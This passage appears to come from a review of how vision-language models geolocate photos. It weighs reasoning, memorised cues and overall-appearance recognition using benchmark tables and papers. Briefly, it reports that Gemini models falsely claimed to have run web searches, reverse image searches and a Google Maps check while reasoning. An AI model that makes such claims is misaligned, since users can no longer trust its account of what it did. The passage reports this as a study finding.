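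| Training of Qwen-VL | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 37.4% |
| Reasoning tuning only | 69.7% | 41.1% |
| Location tuning only | 78.0% | 70.3% |
| Both | 82.4% | 75.2% |

These percentages exclude unusable replies, which only the untrained model gave in any number. Location tuning alone raised city accuracy by 33 points. Reasoning tuning raised it by about 4 points alone and 5 on top of location tuning. Reasoning tuning alone helped more with countries, raising accuracy by 11 points, although location tuning used over 20 times as many images.

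However, the names of the stages are misleading. One of the clues is that houses in central Chile are more likely to have terracotta roofs. Another is that ComfortDelGro taxis are a symbol of Singapore, and the trained model used it to locate a street scene there. These are regional cues like those players put on flashcards. The reasoning stage therefore taught knowledge of cues in words, so its benefit supports the memorised-cue explanation at least as well as the visual-reasoning explanation.

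The location stage also needed little reasoning. An ordinary image classifier, which can't write explanations or consider candidates one by one, reached 67.6 per cent accuracy in identifying cities after training on the same images. The images came from only 72 cities, so a program could do well by learning what each one looks like.

GeoReasoner and GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, both mistook pictures of Eiffel Tower replicas in New York and Hangzhou for pictures of Paris. This was a simple test that a model capable of visual reasoning should pass. o3 later passed a similar test with Tianducheng, a place in Hangzhou that has an Eiffel Tower replica, but it may not have done so by reasoning.

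### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Training on photos with known locations can teach a model regional cues, whatever its developers call the training. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities at all, though it might seem less open to this objection because the model practises its own reasoning rather than copying answers.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. Its measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. Training had made correct answers more frequent without making more problems solvable. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports a similar pattern on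 tasks outside mathematics. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), this happens because a problem the model never solves provides no correct answer to reinforce. By contrast, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can combine simple steps a model already performs into new, longer chains.

If the first group is right about geolocation too, GLOBE's gains would come from knowledge that Qwen already had, as the result for R_vis suggests. This would support the claim that poor use of knowledge held the untrained model back. It would also mean that stored knowledge limits how well a model can do, and that a model which already uses its knowledge well has little to gain from further practice.

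Reinforcement learning can teach a model new cues for geolocation even if it only draws out existing skills in mathematics, because a model is much more likely to guess the right country by luck than to solve a hard equation that way. If it sometimes guesses Austria and sometimes Slovenia, some of its guesses will be right, and GRPO will reinforce them. Over many photos, it could learn to associate a white reflector on the back of a bollard with Slovenia without anybody explaining the rule.

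Li, Zhou and colleagues also concede that clues such as language, architecture and vegetation can narrow a photo down to a region but can't separate two nearby places that share them. Several European cities have Mediterranean buildings, EU flags and signs in English, so even flawless reasoning from these clues couldn't identify the city. They suggest using reasoning to find the region and then comparing the photo with stored pictures from that region. Geo-R's results are consistent with this. The country-to-city instruction brought the 7B model within 2 points of the fully trained system at 750 km, but the trained system was more than twice as accurate at 1 km.

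### A test with held-out squares

Researchers can separate memory from inference by leaving some places out of the training data and testing the model on them. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with text instead of photographs in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They collected over 220,000 short descriptions per city, such as "five-minute walk from the beach", from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. They divided each city into squares, removed a random fifth of the squares from the training data, and trained three models to write a description for a given location.

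The researchers tried several ways of giving the model a location, including an arbitrary number for each square, the coordinates written as text, and a continuous numerical code designed to reflect where places lie in relation to each other. The table shows how closely one model's descriptions of Los Angeles matched the hosts' own in meaning, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Location given to Qwen3.5 as | Places seen in training | Held-out squares |
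|---|---|---|
| Number of the square | 0.559 | 0.493 |
| Coordinates in text | 0.562 | 0.535 |
| Continuous code | 0.554 | 0.543 |

The three versions score almost equally on places seen in training. On held-out squares, the first scores much lower than the other two, because the number of an unfamiliar square gives no information about its surroundings. Copying descriptions from the four nearest known places scores 0.521, so the other two versions did more than copy from nearby places. The differences are small, partly because a description such as "close to restaurants" fits most of a city.

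The experiment shows that models with nearly equal memory can differ in how well they infer what they have not seen, and that testing them on familiar places hides the difference. It provides little direct evidence about photographs. Two of the three models can process images, but none received any, and the task was to describe a given location, the reverse of geolocation. The held-out squares were also small, about half a kilometre across in Los Angeles and a little over a kilometre in London, with training data all around them. Inferring that a beach continues into the next square is much easier than recognising a country from its climate and roads.

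One test would be to train a system such as GLOBE on photographs from every country except, say, Slovenia and Uruguay, and compare its accuracy in those two countries before and after training. If accuracy improved as much there as in the countries included, that would show that the training had taught something general. The base model's original training would still have included both countries, so the test could isolate what GLOBE's training added but could not explain all the abilities the model already had.

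### Predictions of the reasoning view

If reasoning limits accuracy, a model should do better when it works on a photo for longer. The gain should be largest when the model must combine several weak cues, and close to zero when a sign names the town or the photo shows only a lawn. The gain should also be larger for identifying the country than for identifying the exact street.

Hiding one cue should have a limited effect as long as others remain, because the model can use those instead. If someone edits a Slovenian bollard into an Austrian scene, a model that reasons well should notice that the bollard conflicts with the rest of the picture and still answer Austria. o3 did something similar when it rejected false GPS data that did not match the scenery.

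If a model relies on general visual reasoning, then after unlearning Austrian bollards and road signs it could still infer a temperate, mountainous part of Europe from the vegetation and terrain. Its wrong guesses should therefore fall mostly in neighbouring countries rather than scatter across the world. To make them scatter, a developer would have to damage the model's general visual skills.

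## The case for recognising a place by its overall appearance

Older geolocation programs locate many photographs correctly without listing cues or reasoning in words, although *Thinking with Map* criticised them for treating the whole image as a single feature. If vision-language models also owe their accuracy to recognising a place's overall appearance, they settle on a location first and then name cues that fit it.

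### Matching whole pictures

The clearest example is im2gps, the first of these programs, which takes a photo, finds the most similar one among about 6.5 million Flickr photos with known coordinates, and returns that photo's location. Hays and Efros (2008) call this method purely data-driven scene matching in *IM2GPS*. A statement from Carnegie Mellon University, where they developed the program, says it does not look for clues such as clothing, the language on signs or particular plants.

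Hays and Efros's later account, *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization* (2015), lists the measurements their system compares, including a copy of the picture shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, counts of colours and textures, the angles and lengths of straight lines, and the rough areas of ground, sky and upright surfaces. These measurements are too coarse for reading a sign or identifying a bollard.

The test set contained 237 photos, and only about 5 per cent showed recognisable tourist sites. For 16 per cent of the photos, the program's closest match was within 200 km of the true location, 16 times the rate for random guesses. The program matched a narrow street in Barcelona with Mediterranean villages rather than American alleys, but it also matched the Sydney Opera House with a hotel in Mississippi.

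Hays and Efros found that about half of the successful matches were with another photo of the same place. The other half were with a different place nearby that looked similar. Appearance recognition can therefore work on an ordinary street that the system has never seen, as long as it has seen others like it.

### From map cells to coordinates

Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016), in *PlaNet*, replaced the search for similar photos with a neural network. They divided the map into 26,263 cells, smaller where people take more photos, and trained the network on 91 million photos to pick the right cell. The network takes a photo's pixels as input and outputs a probability for every cell. For a photo of a fjord, a smaller version of the network divided most of its probability between Norway and New Zealand.

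PlaNet also played GeoGuessr against ten well-travelled people, who could not pan or zoom. It won 28 of 50 rounds, a margin that could easily be luck, but its median error was 1,132 km, compared with 2,321 km for the people. The human players said they had looked at signs, vegetation, architecture, lane markings and the direction of traffic. PlaNet's developers had not explicitly taught it to use any of these cues.

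*GeoCLIP* builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar if the caption fits the image. Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah (2023), in *GeoCLIP*, used coordinates instead of captions. One encoder turns a photo into an embedding V, and another turns a latitude and longitude into an embedding L of the same length. Training reduces

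loss = −log [ exp(V·L / τ) / Σₖ exp(V·Lₖ / τ) ]

where L is the photo's true location, the sum covers the true location and many wrong ones, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates them. The product V·L is large when the two embeddings are similar, so the loss falls as the photo's embedding moves towards the true location and away from the others. To locate a new photo, GeoCLIP compares it with 100,000 candidate points and picks the most similar.

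GeoCLIP placed 34.5 per cent of the Im2GPS3k photos within 25 km and 69.7 per cent within 750 km. When the researchers trained it on 5 per cent of the data, about 236,000 photos, these figures fell only to 31.1 and 67.6 per cent. The same cut reduced an older classifier's score within 25 km from 28.0 to 9.6 per cent. GeoCLIP needs so few photos because CLIP's image encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, already responds to features that differ between regions.

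GeoCLIP learned quickly from a limited set of photos, and it does no reasoning in words. This weakens the argument that, because GLOBE trained on so few photos, it must have improved its reasoning.

### PIGEON and the human champions

Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, developed a system specifically for GeoGuessr. It also uses CLIP. PIGEON takes four Street View images that together cover a full turn, averages their embeddings, and chooses among 2,203 map cells that follow national and administrative borders. It then compares the average with its training images to pick a point. During training, each cell i gets the target value

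yᵢ = exp(−(dᵢ − d₀) / 75)

where dᵢ is the distance in kilometres from the true location to the centre of cell i, and d₀ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. A cell whose centre is 75 km further away than the correct one still gets a value of 0.37. In this way, PIGEON learns which cells are close together.

On 5,000 new locations, PIGEON named the right country for 92.0 per cent, with a median error of 44.4 km and an average score of 4,525 points. Later vision-language models have similar average scores on *GeoGuessBench*, although they were tested on different pictures and PIGEON had a whole panorama.

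Haas and colleagues then entered PIGEON in 458 matches against people who did not know they were playing a program. The human players could move along the road, while PIGEON had only the four images, but it still did better than players in the Champion Division, the top 0.01 per cent. It also won all six games against one of the world's best professionals, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the two were evenly matched.

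A second version, PIGEOTTO, takes a single photo as input and was trained on about 4.5 million Flickr and Wikipedia images. The table compares it with the earlier programs on the 237 photos in the im2gps test.

| Program | Within 200 km | Within 750 km | Within 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| im2gps, original version | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| im2gps, improved version | 32.1% | 35.4% | 51.9% |
| PlaNet | 37.6% | 53.6% | 71.3% |
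| PIGEOTTO | 63.3% | 82.3% | 91.1% |

PIGEOTTO also placed 65.7 per cent of a separate set of Street View images within 750 km. Its training included no Street View images, so it could not have learned the traces that Google's cameras leave. Of the test locations, 92 per cent were more than 100 metres from any Flickr photo in its training set, so it must have learned something about regions as well as individual spots.

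On Im2GPS3k, PIGEOTTO placed 36.7 per cent of photos within 25 km and 72.4 per cent within 750 km. Geo-R, which reasons from country to city, did only about 5 percentage points better at 25 km and 3 points better at 750 km. Most of Geo-R's accuracy is therefore possible without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 beat PIGEOTTO by almost 20 points at 25 km, but its advantage could come from wider knowledge or reading signs as well as from reasoning.

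These programs show that a system can identify a place directly from pixels, but not that vision-language models do so. The models' explanations provide some evidence on whether they do.

### Good guesses with poor explanations

If a model recognises a place first and finds reasons afterwards, its guesses should be better than its explanations. The results of GeoRC, the benchmark with explanations by champion players, fit this. To score a model, Talreja and colleagues had a language model compare each point in its explanation with an expert's whole explanation and rate the similarity from 0 to 100. The average is the precision, P. They then compared each of the expert's points with the model's whole explanation, which gives the recall, R. The final score combines the two:

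F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that lists everything in sight can have high recall but will have low precision, while a model that gives only one good reason will have the opposite problem. The F1 scores below are averages over scenes, so they differ a little from F1 scores calculated from the average precision and recall.

| Source of the explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
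| Experts, compared with each other | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Invented from the answer, no image | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |
| Expert's explanation of another scene | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | – |

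The two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, had lower precision than the explanations invented without the image. Their slightly higher F1 scores come entirely from recall. But the comparison is unfair, because the model that invented explanations knew the correct country and city. Llama named the wrong country in 42 per cent of scenes, and reasons for the wrong country will seldom match an expert's. If those explanations had scored zero, the rest would have averaged about 41, close to the commercial models. The true figure is probably lower, but wrong guesses about the country explain at least part of Llama's low score.

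Wrong guesses can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored below the experts, because it named the right country in 90 per cent of scenes. Even if its explanations for the scenes it got wrong had all scored zero, those for the scenes it got right would have averaged only about 44, well below the experts' 57. Its precision was almost as high as the experts', so most of what it mentioned was relevant. Its recall was lower because it left out much of the evidence that the experts cited. It may have recognised the country without that evidence, used the evidence without mentioning it, or written a shorter answer.

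One of the invented details also fits Hays's suggestion that models produce their evidence after the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a scene in Ukraine. Its explanation cited faint Cyrillic letters on a bus stop as part of the name of a nearby city, Zolotonosha, and reported a check on Google Maps, which the model could not access. A model that had already selected Ukraine might well generate such details, whereas one that depended on reading the bus stop would have needed real letters.

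### A catalogue of cues in the weights

A model that explains its guess poorly may still have used the cues. English speakers know that "a big red car" sounds right and "a red big car" sounds wrong, but few of them can state the rule. A model could likewise respond to the reflector on a bollard without being able to report it. It could also rely on valid cues that the experts never use, and naming those would earn it little credit on GeoRC.

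A network like PlaNet might also contain a catalogue of cues even though nobody gave it one. Its last layer works with 2,048 features, numbers that the earlier layers calculate from the picture. For two map cells A and B,

log [P(A) / P(B)] = (b_A − b_B) + (w_A1 − w_B1) f₁ + … + (w_An − w_Bn) fₙ

where f₁ to fₙ are the features, each w is a weight that links one feature to one cell, and each b is a cell's starting score. Taking the logarithm of the formula for combining cues gives an expression of the same form, with one term for the prior and one for each cue. PlaNet's weights w form a table of 2,048 features by 26,263 cells. That is almost 54 million numbers, more than half of the whole network.

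So PlaNet does contain a table of features and places. Whether that table counts as cue knowledge depends on what the features measure. The calculation is the same whether f₁ responds to yellow centre lines or to a mixture of haze, grass colour and horizon height.

Weyand and colleagues tested which parts of a picture PlaNet relies on by moving a grey box over the picture and recording how the model's confidence in the correct location changed. In a Norwegian scene, covering the snowy mountains lowered confidence most, and covering the ordinary house in the foreground had less effect. In a picture of Shanghai, covering the palm trees raised confidence, because palms are uncommon there. A cue whose likelihood ratio counts against Shanghai would have this effect. Weyand and colleagues describe PlaNet as combining several visible cues.

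Haas and colleagues make a similar claim about PIGEON. For one image from Canada and one from New Zealand, they mapped the areas that contributed most to a match with the correct country. The maps highlighted features such as vegetation, road markings, utility poles and signs. They conclude that PIGEON learned strategies found in GeoGuessr guides without being taught them directly. But its training captions did state the climate and the side of the road on which people drive. Adding such facts to captions that gave only the location reduced the median error from 49.4 to 44.4 km.

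Both kinds of map show which parts of a picture matter, but not why. A highlighted roadside might matter for its bollard or for the colour of its grass. Large objects such as mountains and palm trees also contribute a lot to a scene's overall look, so their influence is consistent with appearance recognition. The evidence for a catalogue of regional cues would be stronger if replacing one small object, such as a bollard, with another region's version moved the model's guess to that region.

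PIGEON's averaging of image embeddings gives some support to the appearance view. A decisive cue is often visible in only one of the four directions, and averaging dilutes it. Haas and colleagues tried methods that could give one image more weight than the others, but the plain average worked better. This would be surprising if PIGEON depended on a single cue, such as a distinctive pole, although the more flexible methods may just have needed more training data.

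### Removing a cue or disturbing the layout

If a model relies on overall appearance, removing one small cue should hardly affect its accuracy. A bollard covers few pixels, and the fields, sky and road look much the same without it. Replacing an Austrian bollard with a Slovenian one should not change the model's guess to Slovenia. On the reasoning view, a model can also cope with losing one cue, but only if others remain. The clearest test is therefore a scene in which the bollard is the only good cue a person can find. A model that recognises the scene's overall appearance should do equally well without the bollard.

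Disturbing the layout should do more damage. Cutting a picture into large squares and shuffling them destroys the composition but leaves many signs and bollards whole, so a model that looks up individual cues can still use them. In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of change on CLIP.

The layout test may not clearly show whether a model relies on overall appearance or on specific cues. The original im2gps was very sensitive to layout, so cropping a picture or shifting the horizon could hide a good match. Hays and Efros later added separate counts of colours and textures for the ground, the sky and upright surfaces, which depend less on layout. With these and other improvements, accuracy within 200 km doubled. A model that relies mainly on colour and texture could therefore recognise a region's appearance even in a shuffled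 picture. Shuffling can also cut objects such as bollards in half, which would harm a model that relies on them as cues.

The appearance view also predicts that making a model unlearn particular cues will do little to reduce its ability to locate photos. A model that no longer associated any bollard with Austria would still recognise Austrian villages and hillsides. To remove that ability, a developer would have to make the model unlearn the association between the overall appearance of scenes and their locations.

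## Whether longer reasoning improves accuracy

Many vision-language models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. Adjusting it changes neither the photograph nor the model's weights, so any gain in accuracy comes from better use of the information already in them. The setting therefore tests the three explanations more directly than a comparison between different models does.

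Longer reasoning should improve accuracy under the visual-reasoning view, especially when a photo contains several weak cues, but only slightly under the cue-knowledge view. Under the appearance view, the model has in effect chosen a place before it writes anything, so further text would mostly justify that choice, and would reduce accuracy if it led the model to abandon a good initial choice.

None of the three views predicts that longer reasoning will improve the model's vision. Unless the model has a zoom tool, the encoder processes the picture once, and every later step uses the same encoding. Extra steps can use a detail that the model had ignored, but they can't recover one that the encoder has lost, such as a reflector.

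### Three effort settings on the same pictures

Qian and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 on their EarthWhere benchmark. On the country questions, going from medium to high effort raised o3's accuracy by 1.3 per cent and did not improve o4-mini's. It lowered GPT-5's by 1.5 per cent with web search and 2.5 per cent without.

These are probably relative changes, because a score on 500 questions can change only in steps of 0.2 points, and the exact figure for GPT-5 with search, 1.47, is not a multiple of 0.2. GPT-5 scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.4 per cent, so its larger drop was less than two points, or at most eight questions. Chance could easily produce that drop.

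Qian and colleagues conclude that these questions don't require much reasoning, but the questions seem well suited to it. The filters had removed most of the revealing text, and the wrong options were usually neighbouring countries, so a model often had to weigh several weak cues. The lack of improvement suggests that the models either did not know which cue belonged to which neighbour or could not see the cues. However, medium effort already allows a good deal of reasoning, so this comparison can't show how much the first few steps improve accuracy.

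Qian and colleagues also tested low effort on the street-level puzzles. With web search on, going from low to medium effort raised the average score for place names by about 3 points on the mostly Chinese Bilibili puzzles (a relative gain of 14.0 per cent) and about 4 points on the mostly Western YouTube ones (5.9 per cent). High effort did not improve on medium, with the average over both sites going from 51.5 to 50.7. They infer that moderate reasoning helps a model interpret detailed pictures and that more of it brings diminishing returns.

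The YouTube half of this result is very uncertain because it comes from only 26 puzzles. o3's score there rose from 79.7 at medium effort to 90.1 at high, a difference of fewer than three puzzles. Without search, its score fell by the same 10.4 points between low and medium effort, so both changes look like noise.

The YouTube gain may also depend on a copying error. Qian and colleagues' main results give GPT-5 a score of 83.1 at medium effort with search, but their appendix lists 83.1 as the score without search and 69.9 as the score with it. The clue-use score beneath the 83.1 in the main results matches the one in the appendix for the run with search, so 69.9 is more likely to be the correct score with search. If so, YouTube scores did not rise between low and medium effort, and the average over both sites was 49.3 at medium and 50.7 at high.

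The appendix also gives scores without search. The table shows averages for the three models.

| Average score for place names | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilibili, with search | 21.4 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| Bilibili, no search | 23.8 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| YouTube, with search | 74.2 | 78.6 (74.2 if corrected) | 77.7 |
| YouTube, no search | 74.6 | 74.1 | 73.3 |

Without search, more reasoning effort did not improve accuracy on either site. On Bilibili, which has 141 of these puzzles, all three models scored slightly lower at high effort than at low. The gain at medium effort appeared only when the models could search, so search may explain it. On Bilibili, all three models scored lower with search than without it at low effort, but higher with it at medium effort. The extra steps may have helped them write better queries or discard misleading results, which is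 reasoning about web pages more than about the photograph.

GPT-5 appeared to use more of the human-checked clues as its effort increased, though it may just have written fuller summaries of its reasoning. On Bilibili with search, its clue-use score rose from 0.09 at low effort to 0.31 at high, while its answers improved by less than 3 points. On YouTube, its clue-use score rose from 0.18 to 0.32, but its answers got worse. o4-mini's clue-use score fell slightly on both sites as effort increased.

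### How gains and losses can cancel

A flat average doesn't prove that extra reasoning leaves the answers alone. Suppose that a model is right on a share a of the pictures at low effort, and that longer reasoning corrects a share g of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × g − a × h

The more accurate a model already is, the more reliable its revisions must be to improve its accuracy, because it has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to spoil. If a model corrects 15 per cent of its mistakes and spoils 10 per cent of its correct answers, it gains 6 points and loses 6 when it starts at 60 per cent accuracy, but gains 1.5 and loses 9 when it starts at 90 per cent.

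Average accuracy can't show whether longer reasoning leaves a model's answers unchanged or corrects some while introducing as many new mistakes. Comparing answers image by image would distinguish these cases, as long as researchers ran each setting several times to measure how often answers change by chance. If the cue-knowledge or appearance view is right, longer reasoning should produce few changes that persist across runs. Many corrections offset by many new mistakes would suggest that reasoning affects the answers and that the models are bad at checking their guesses.

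### Turning reasoning off

Some models can answer with or without a reasoning stage, and comparing the two gives a bigger contrast than comparing medium with high reasoning. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Chinese research institute BAAI, compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. The team collected 281 new images for eight kinds of visual question, and each model answered every question four times. For 44 of the images, the whole prompt was "Guess the location".

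Across the eight kinds of question, the reasoning models wrote more about clues, knowledge and strategies, but the team found no notable gain in accuracy. That finding covers charts, puzzles and spatial questions as well as geolocation. With only 44 photographs, the test could also have missed a geolocation gain of several points. A later version of the report adds Gemini 3 Pro, which did much better on the visual questions, but it compares the model with older ones and does not test it with reasoning on and off.

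The team's text questions help explain the result. Reasoning models consistently did better than their counterparts on difficult problems and puzzles, but the benefit was inconsistent on 39 questions about obscure facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 58.3 to 63.5 per cent with reasoning on, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 71.8 to 68.6, partly because it declined to answer more often. GPT-5 scored 74.4 per cent at its minimal setting, 82.7 at low, and 84.0 at both medium and high. A short period of reasoning apparently helped it recall some facts, with no further gain beyond the medium setting.

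Longer reasoning did not help much with geolocation or with the other visual questions, some of which were puzzles. The geolocation result would fit a task that is more like recalling facts, such as where a kind of pole occurs, than solving puzzles. But poor vision could also limit accuracy on all of these questions, however long the model reasons.

Wu and colleagues found that telling an untrained 7B model to think step by step also had little effect, while specifying the order of the steps helped far more.

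### GPT-4.1 and o3 on street scenes

IMAGEO-Bench allows a comparison on many more pictures. Li and colleagues gave the same pictures and prompt to GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, and to o3, which was released the same month and has one.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, right country | 88.9% | 88.7% |
| Street scenes, right city | 39.6% | 42.0% |
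| Street scenes, median error | 10.5 km | 8.2 km |
| US places, right state | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| US places, right city | 20.7% | 23.9% |
| US places, median error | 236.1 km | 214.3 km |

o3 was no better at naming the country. Its lead of 2.4 points on cities is more than chance would usually produce with 6,152 pictures, and it had a similar lead on the American places. For this it used over 1,000 more tokens per street scene (tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write) and cost almost three times as much, about 1.5 cents against 0.5.

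The visual-reasoning view predicted a larger gain for countries than for exact places, the opposite of what was found. Both models correctly named the country in almost nine out of ten scenes, which left less room for improvement, but it is still surprising that o3 gained nothing. Once a model has identified the country, reasoning may help it choose between cities, for example by recalling where a shop chain operates or a dialling code is used.

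The contrast is weakened because neither model answered directly. The prompt required every model to reason step by step and to comment on landmarks, text, cultural indicators and surroundings before giving the location, so the table only compares some written reasoning with more of it. The two models also differ in their training. If OpenAI trained o3 on location tasks, as Daniel Kang suggested, o3's small advantage could have come from knowledge rather than longer reasoning.

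### Longer is not always better reasoning

The results for the ten models in IMAGEO-Bench show no sign that longer answers are more accurate. GPT-4.1-mini used 3,245 tokens per street scene, more than o3's 2,912, but named the right city in only 34.7 per cent of scenes. Llama 3.2 90B used 7,211 tokens and scored 26.3 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used 1,367 and scored highest. The token counts include the prompt and the image, which models tokenise differently, so they are only a rough measure of reasoning length.

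Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner example in *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards*. The model had to match a street-level panorama with one of five satellite images. The wrong images came from nearby, so knowing which countries use which bollards did not help, and the model had to compare the layout of roads and buildings. Before further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 19.0 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and wrote 205 tokens on average. After training to imitate worked explanations, it wrote 1,128 tokens and scored 23.1 per cent. After reinforcement learning as well, it wrote 379 tokens and scored 82.4 per cent.

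Xu and colleagues found that much of the longest output was repetition. Their reinforcement learning also penalised repetition and excess length, so the shorter text did not necessarily cause the higher score. But their task depends almost entirely on visual reasoning, and output length was a poor measure of how well the model reasoned. Photo geolocation could therefore also rely on visual reasoning even if longer output does not improve accuracy. An effort setting changes how much a model writes, and a model that reasons badly may only produce more bad reasoning.

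### Fitting the length to the picture

If longer reasoning spoils some correct answers, a model could avoid part of the loss by reasoning at length only about difficult pictures. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* presents a system called Geo-ADAPT that is meant to do this. Its researchers first scored how easily a reasoning model could locate each training picture:

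L = V × [(1 − α) + α × e^(−γd) × e^(−γ × max(0, d − s))]

V measures how much of the picture shows things that tend to reveal a location, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance d is the error in kilometres of GRE, the system trained partly on o3's explanations. The distance s is the error of GeoRanker, which compares a photo with stored ones. The researchers set α to 0.6 and γ to 0.01. If both systems are 10 km off, L is 0.94 × V. If GRE is 100 km off and GeoRanker only 20 km, L falls to 0.50 × V.

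The training signal for length uses a simpler rule, which counts a picture as needing long reasoning if GRE's error exceeds GeoRanker's by more than 50 km. Training rewards the model, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, for correctly predicting whether a picture needs long reasoning from the image alone, and for mentioning things that are really in the picture. A later stage rewards accurate locations.

The researchers also wrote longer worked explanations for about 16,000 of the 51,000 pictures. For each one, they retrieved the three most similar photos, extracted shared features such as architectural style, and kept the features that fitted at least two of the three.

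The researchers then retrained the model, leaving out one component each time. The distance columns below show results on Im2GPS3k, and the other two show results on the researchers' own test pictures.

| Version of Geo-ADAPT | Within 25 km | Within 750 km | Right city | Right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45.3% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 89.2% |
| No reward for judging length | 44.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 88.6% |
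| No longer explanations | 43.2% | 75.4% | 53.1% | 87.5% |
| No reward for the location | 40.4% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 86.3% |

Removing the length reward lowered accuracy by about one point, which could be just variation between training runs. Removing the longer explanations lowered it by about two points. But those explanations contain features taken from similar-looking photos, so the model learns from them what a region looks like as well as how to reason about it. The researchers blame fixed-length reasoning for errors in earlier systems, but they did not test versions of their model that always reason briefly or always reason at length.

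Geo-ADAPT's outputs for the two worked examples differed by only 46 tokens, with 202 for an ordinary American strip mall and 156 for the Olympic rings in Atlanta. The strip mall output cited the street number 17510 and two neighbouring shops, a Cold Stone Creamery and a Paris Baguette, and named a shopping centre in Tampa, Florida. Gemini 2.5 Flash's output for the same picture was 318 tokens long, reported no legible address, and gave the coordinates of the middle of the contiguous United States.

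Geo-ADAPT did better here because it read a number that Gemini missed and linked that number to an address. The paper credits it with finding the exact shopping centre, but Geo-ADAPT's coordinates are about 40 km from the recorded ones. Either the address was wrong or the picture's location tag was only approximate.

### A correct answer considered and dropped

EarthWhere includes a case that Qian and colleagues call overthinking. GLM-4.5V had to name a city beside a large body of water in a photo taken from an aeroplane, with a hint that the place was probably in China. The city was Dalian, in the north-east. The model suggested Xiamen, considered Qingdao, and returned to Xiamen. It then raised Dalian but rejected it because "Dalian's coastline is different", without explaining how. It finally answered Xiamen, citing the bay and the nearby islands.

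Qian and colleagues suspect that a long chain of reasoning full of second thoughts left the model stuck in hesitation. But Xiamen was the first city the model named, so a shorter chain would probably have produced the same wrong answer. Longer reasoning did bring up the right city, Dalian. The model failed at the checking stage, when it should have compared the two cities' coastlines with the one in the picture. It may not have known Dalian's coastline well enough.

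Longer reasoning can also include made-up checks, which add length and apparent confidence but no evidence. The FlagEval team found that Gemini models constantly made false claims of having run web searches and reverse image searches while reasoning about visual questions.

### The stage that benefits

Longer reasoning seems to help most after a model recognises a cue and before it settles on a place, when it recalls what it knows and narrows down the candidates. GPT-5's early gain on obscure facts and o3's small advantage on cities fit this, as does the fact that Dalian came up only after several other suggestions. The first steps appear to help most. There is little evidence that further steps make the final check more reliable, and a model that has failed to read a street number can't recover it by reasoning for longer.

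This counts against the idea that current models are inaccurate mainly because they stop reasoning too soon. It doesn't settle whether stored cues or overall appearance matters more, since longer reasoning would have little effect on accuracy under either view.

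## Whether zooming into the image improves accuracy

Unlike longer reasoning, a zoom tool gives a model a second look at the picture. The model picks a rectangle, a program crops and enlarges it, and the encoder processes the result as a new image. The crop adds no facts about regions and no inference, so if it improves accuracy, the model was probably not seeing the cues well enough before. Each crop also brings some extra written reasoning, but more reasoning alone does little for accuracy.

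A crop from the original photo can restore detail lost when a system shrinks the photo before encoding it, as many systems do with large images. *GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit of 2 million pixels, while its panoramas have over 8 million. Each side therefore shrinks by about half, and a reflector ten pixels tall ends up five pixels tall. If the encoder already received the photo at full size, enlarging part of it only spreads the same detail over more patches.

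If the cue-knowledge view is right, zooming should help when a small object, such as a bollard, distinguishes two regions and the model has learned which region it belongs to. If the appearance view is right, zooming should make little difference to guesses about the region, because a scene's overall look is still visible in a smaller image. Under any of the three views, a closer look at a sign could help a model find the exact spot. The effect of zooming on country or region guesses is therefore better evidence for choosing between the views than its effect on street-level guesses.

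### How GeoVista works through a picture

GeoVista is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Wang and colleagues trained to alternate between reasoning and using tools. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a thought about what it sees and what it needs to find out.
2. It requests either a crop, by giving the corners of a rectangle, or a web search, by writing a query.
3. A program carries out the request and returns the enlarged crop or up to ten text results.
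4. The program adds the result to the record of everything so far, and the model reads the record and starts again.

The loop ends when the model gives its answer or reaches the turn limit, which was six during training.

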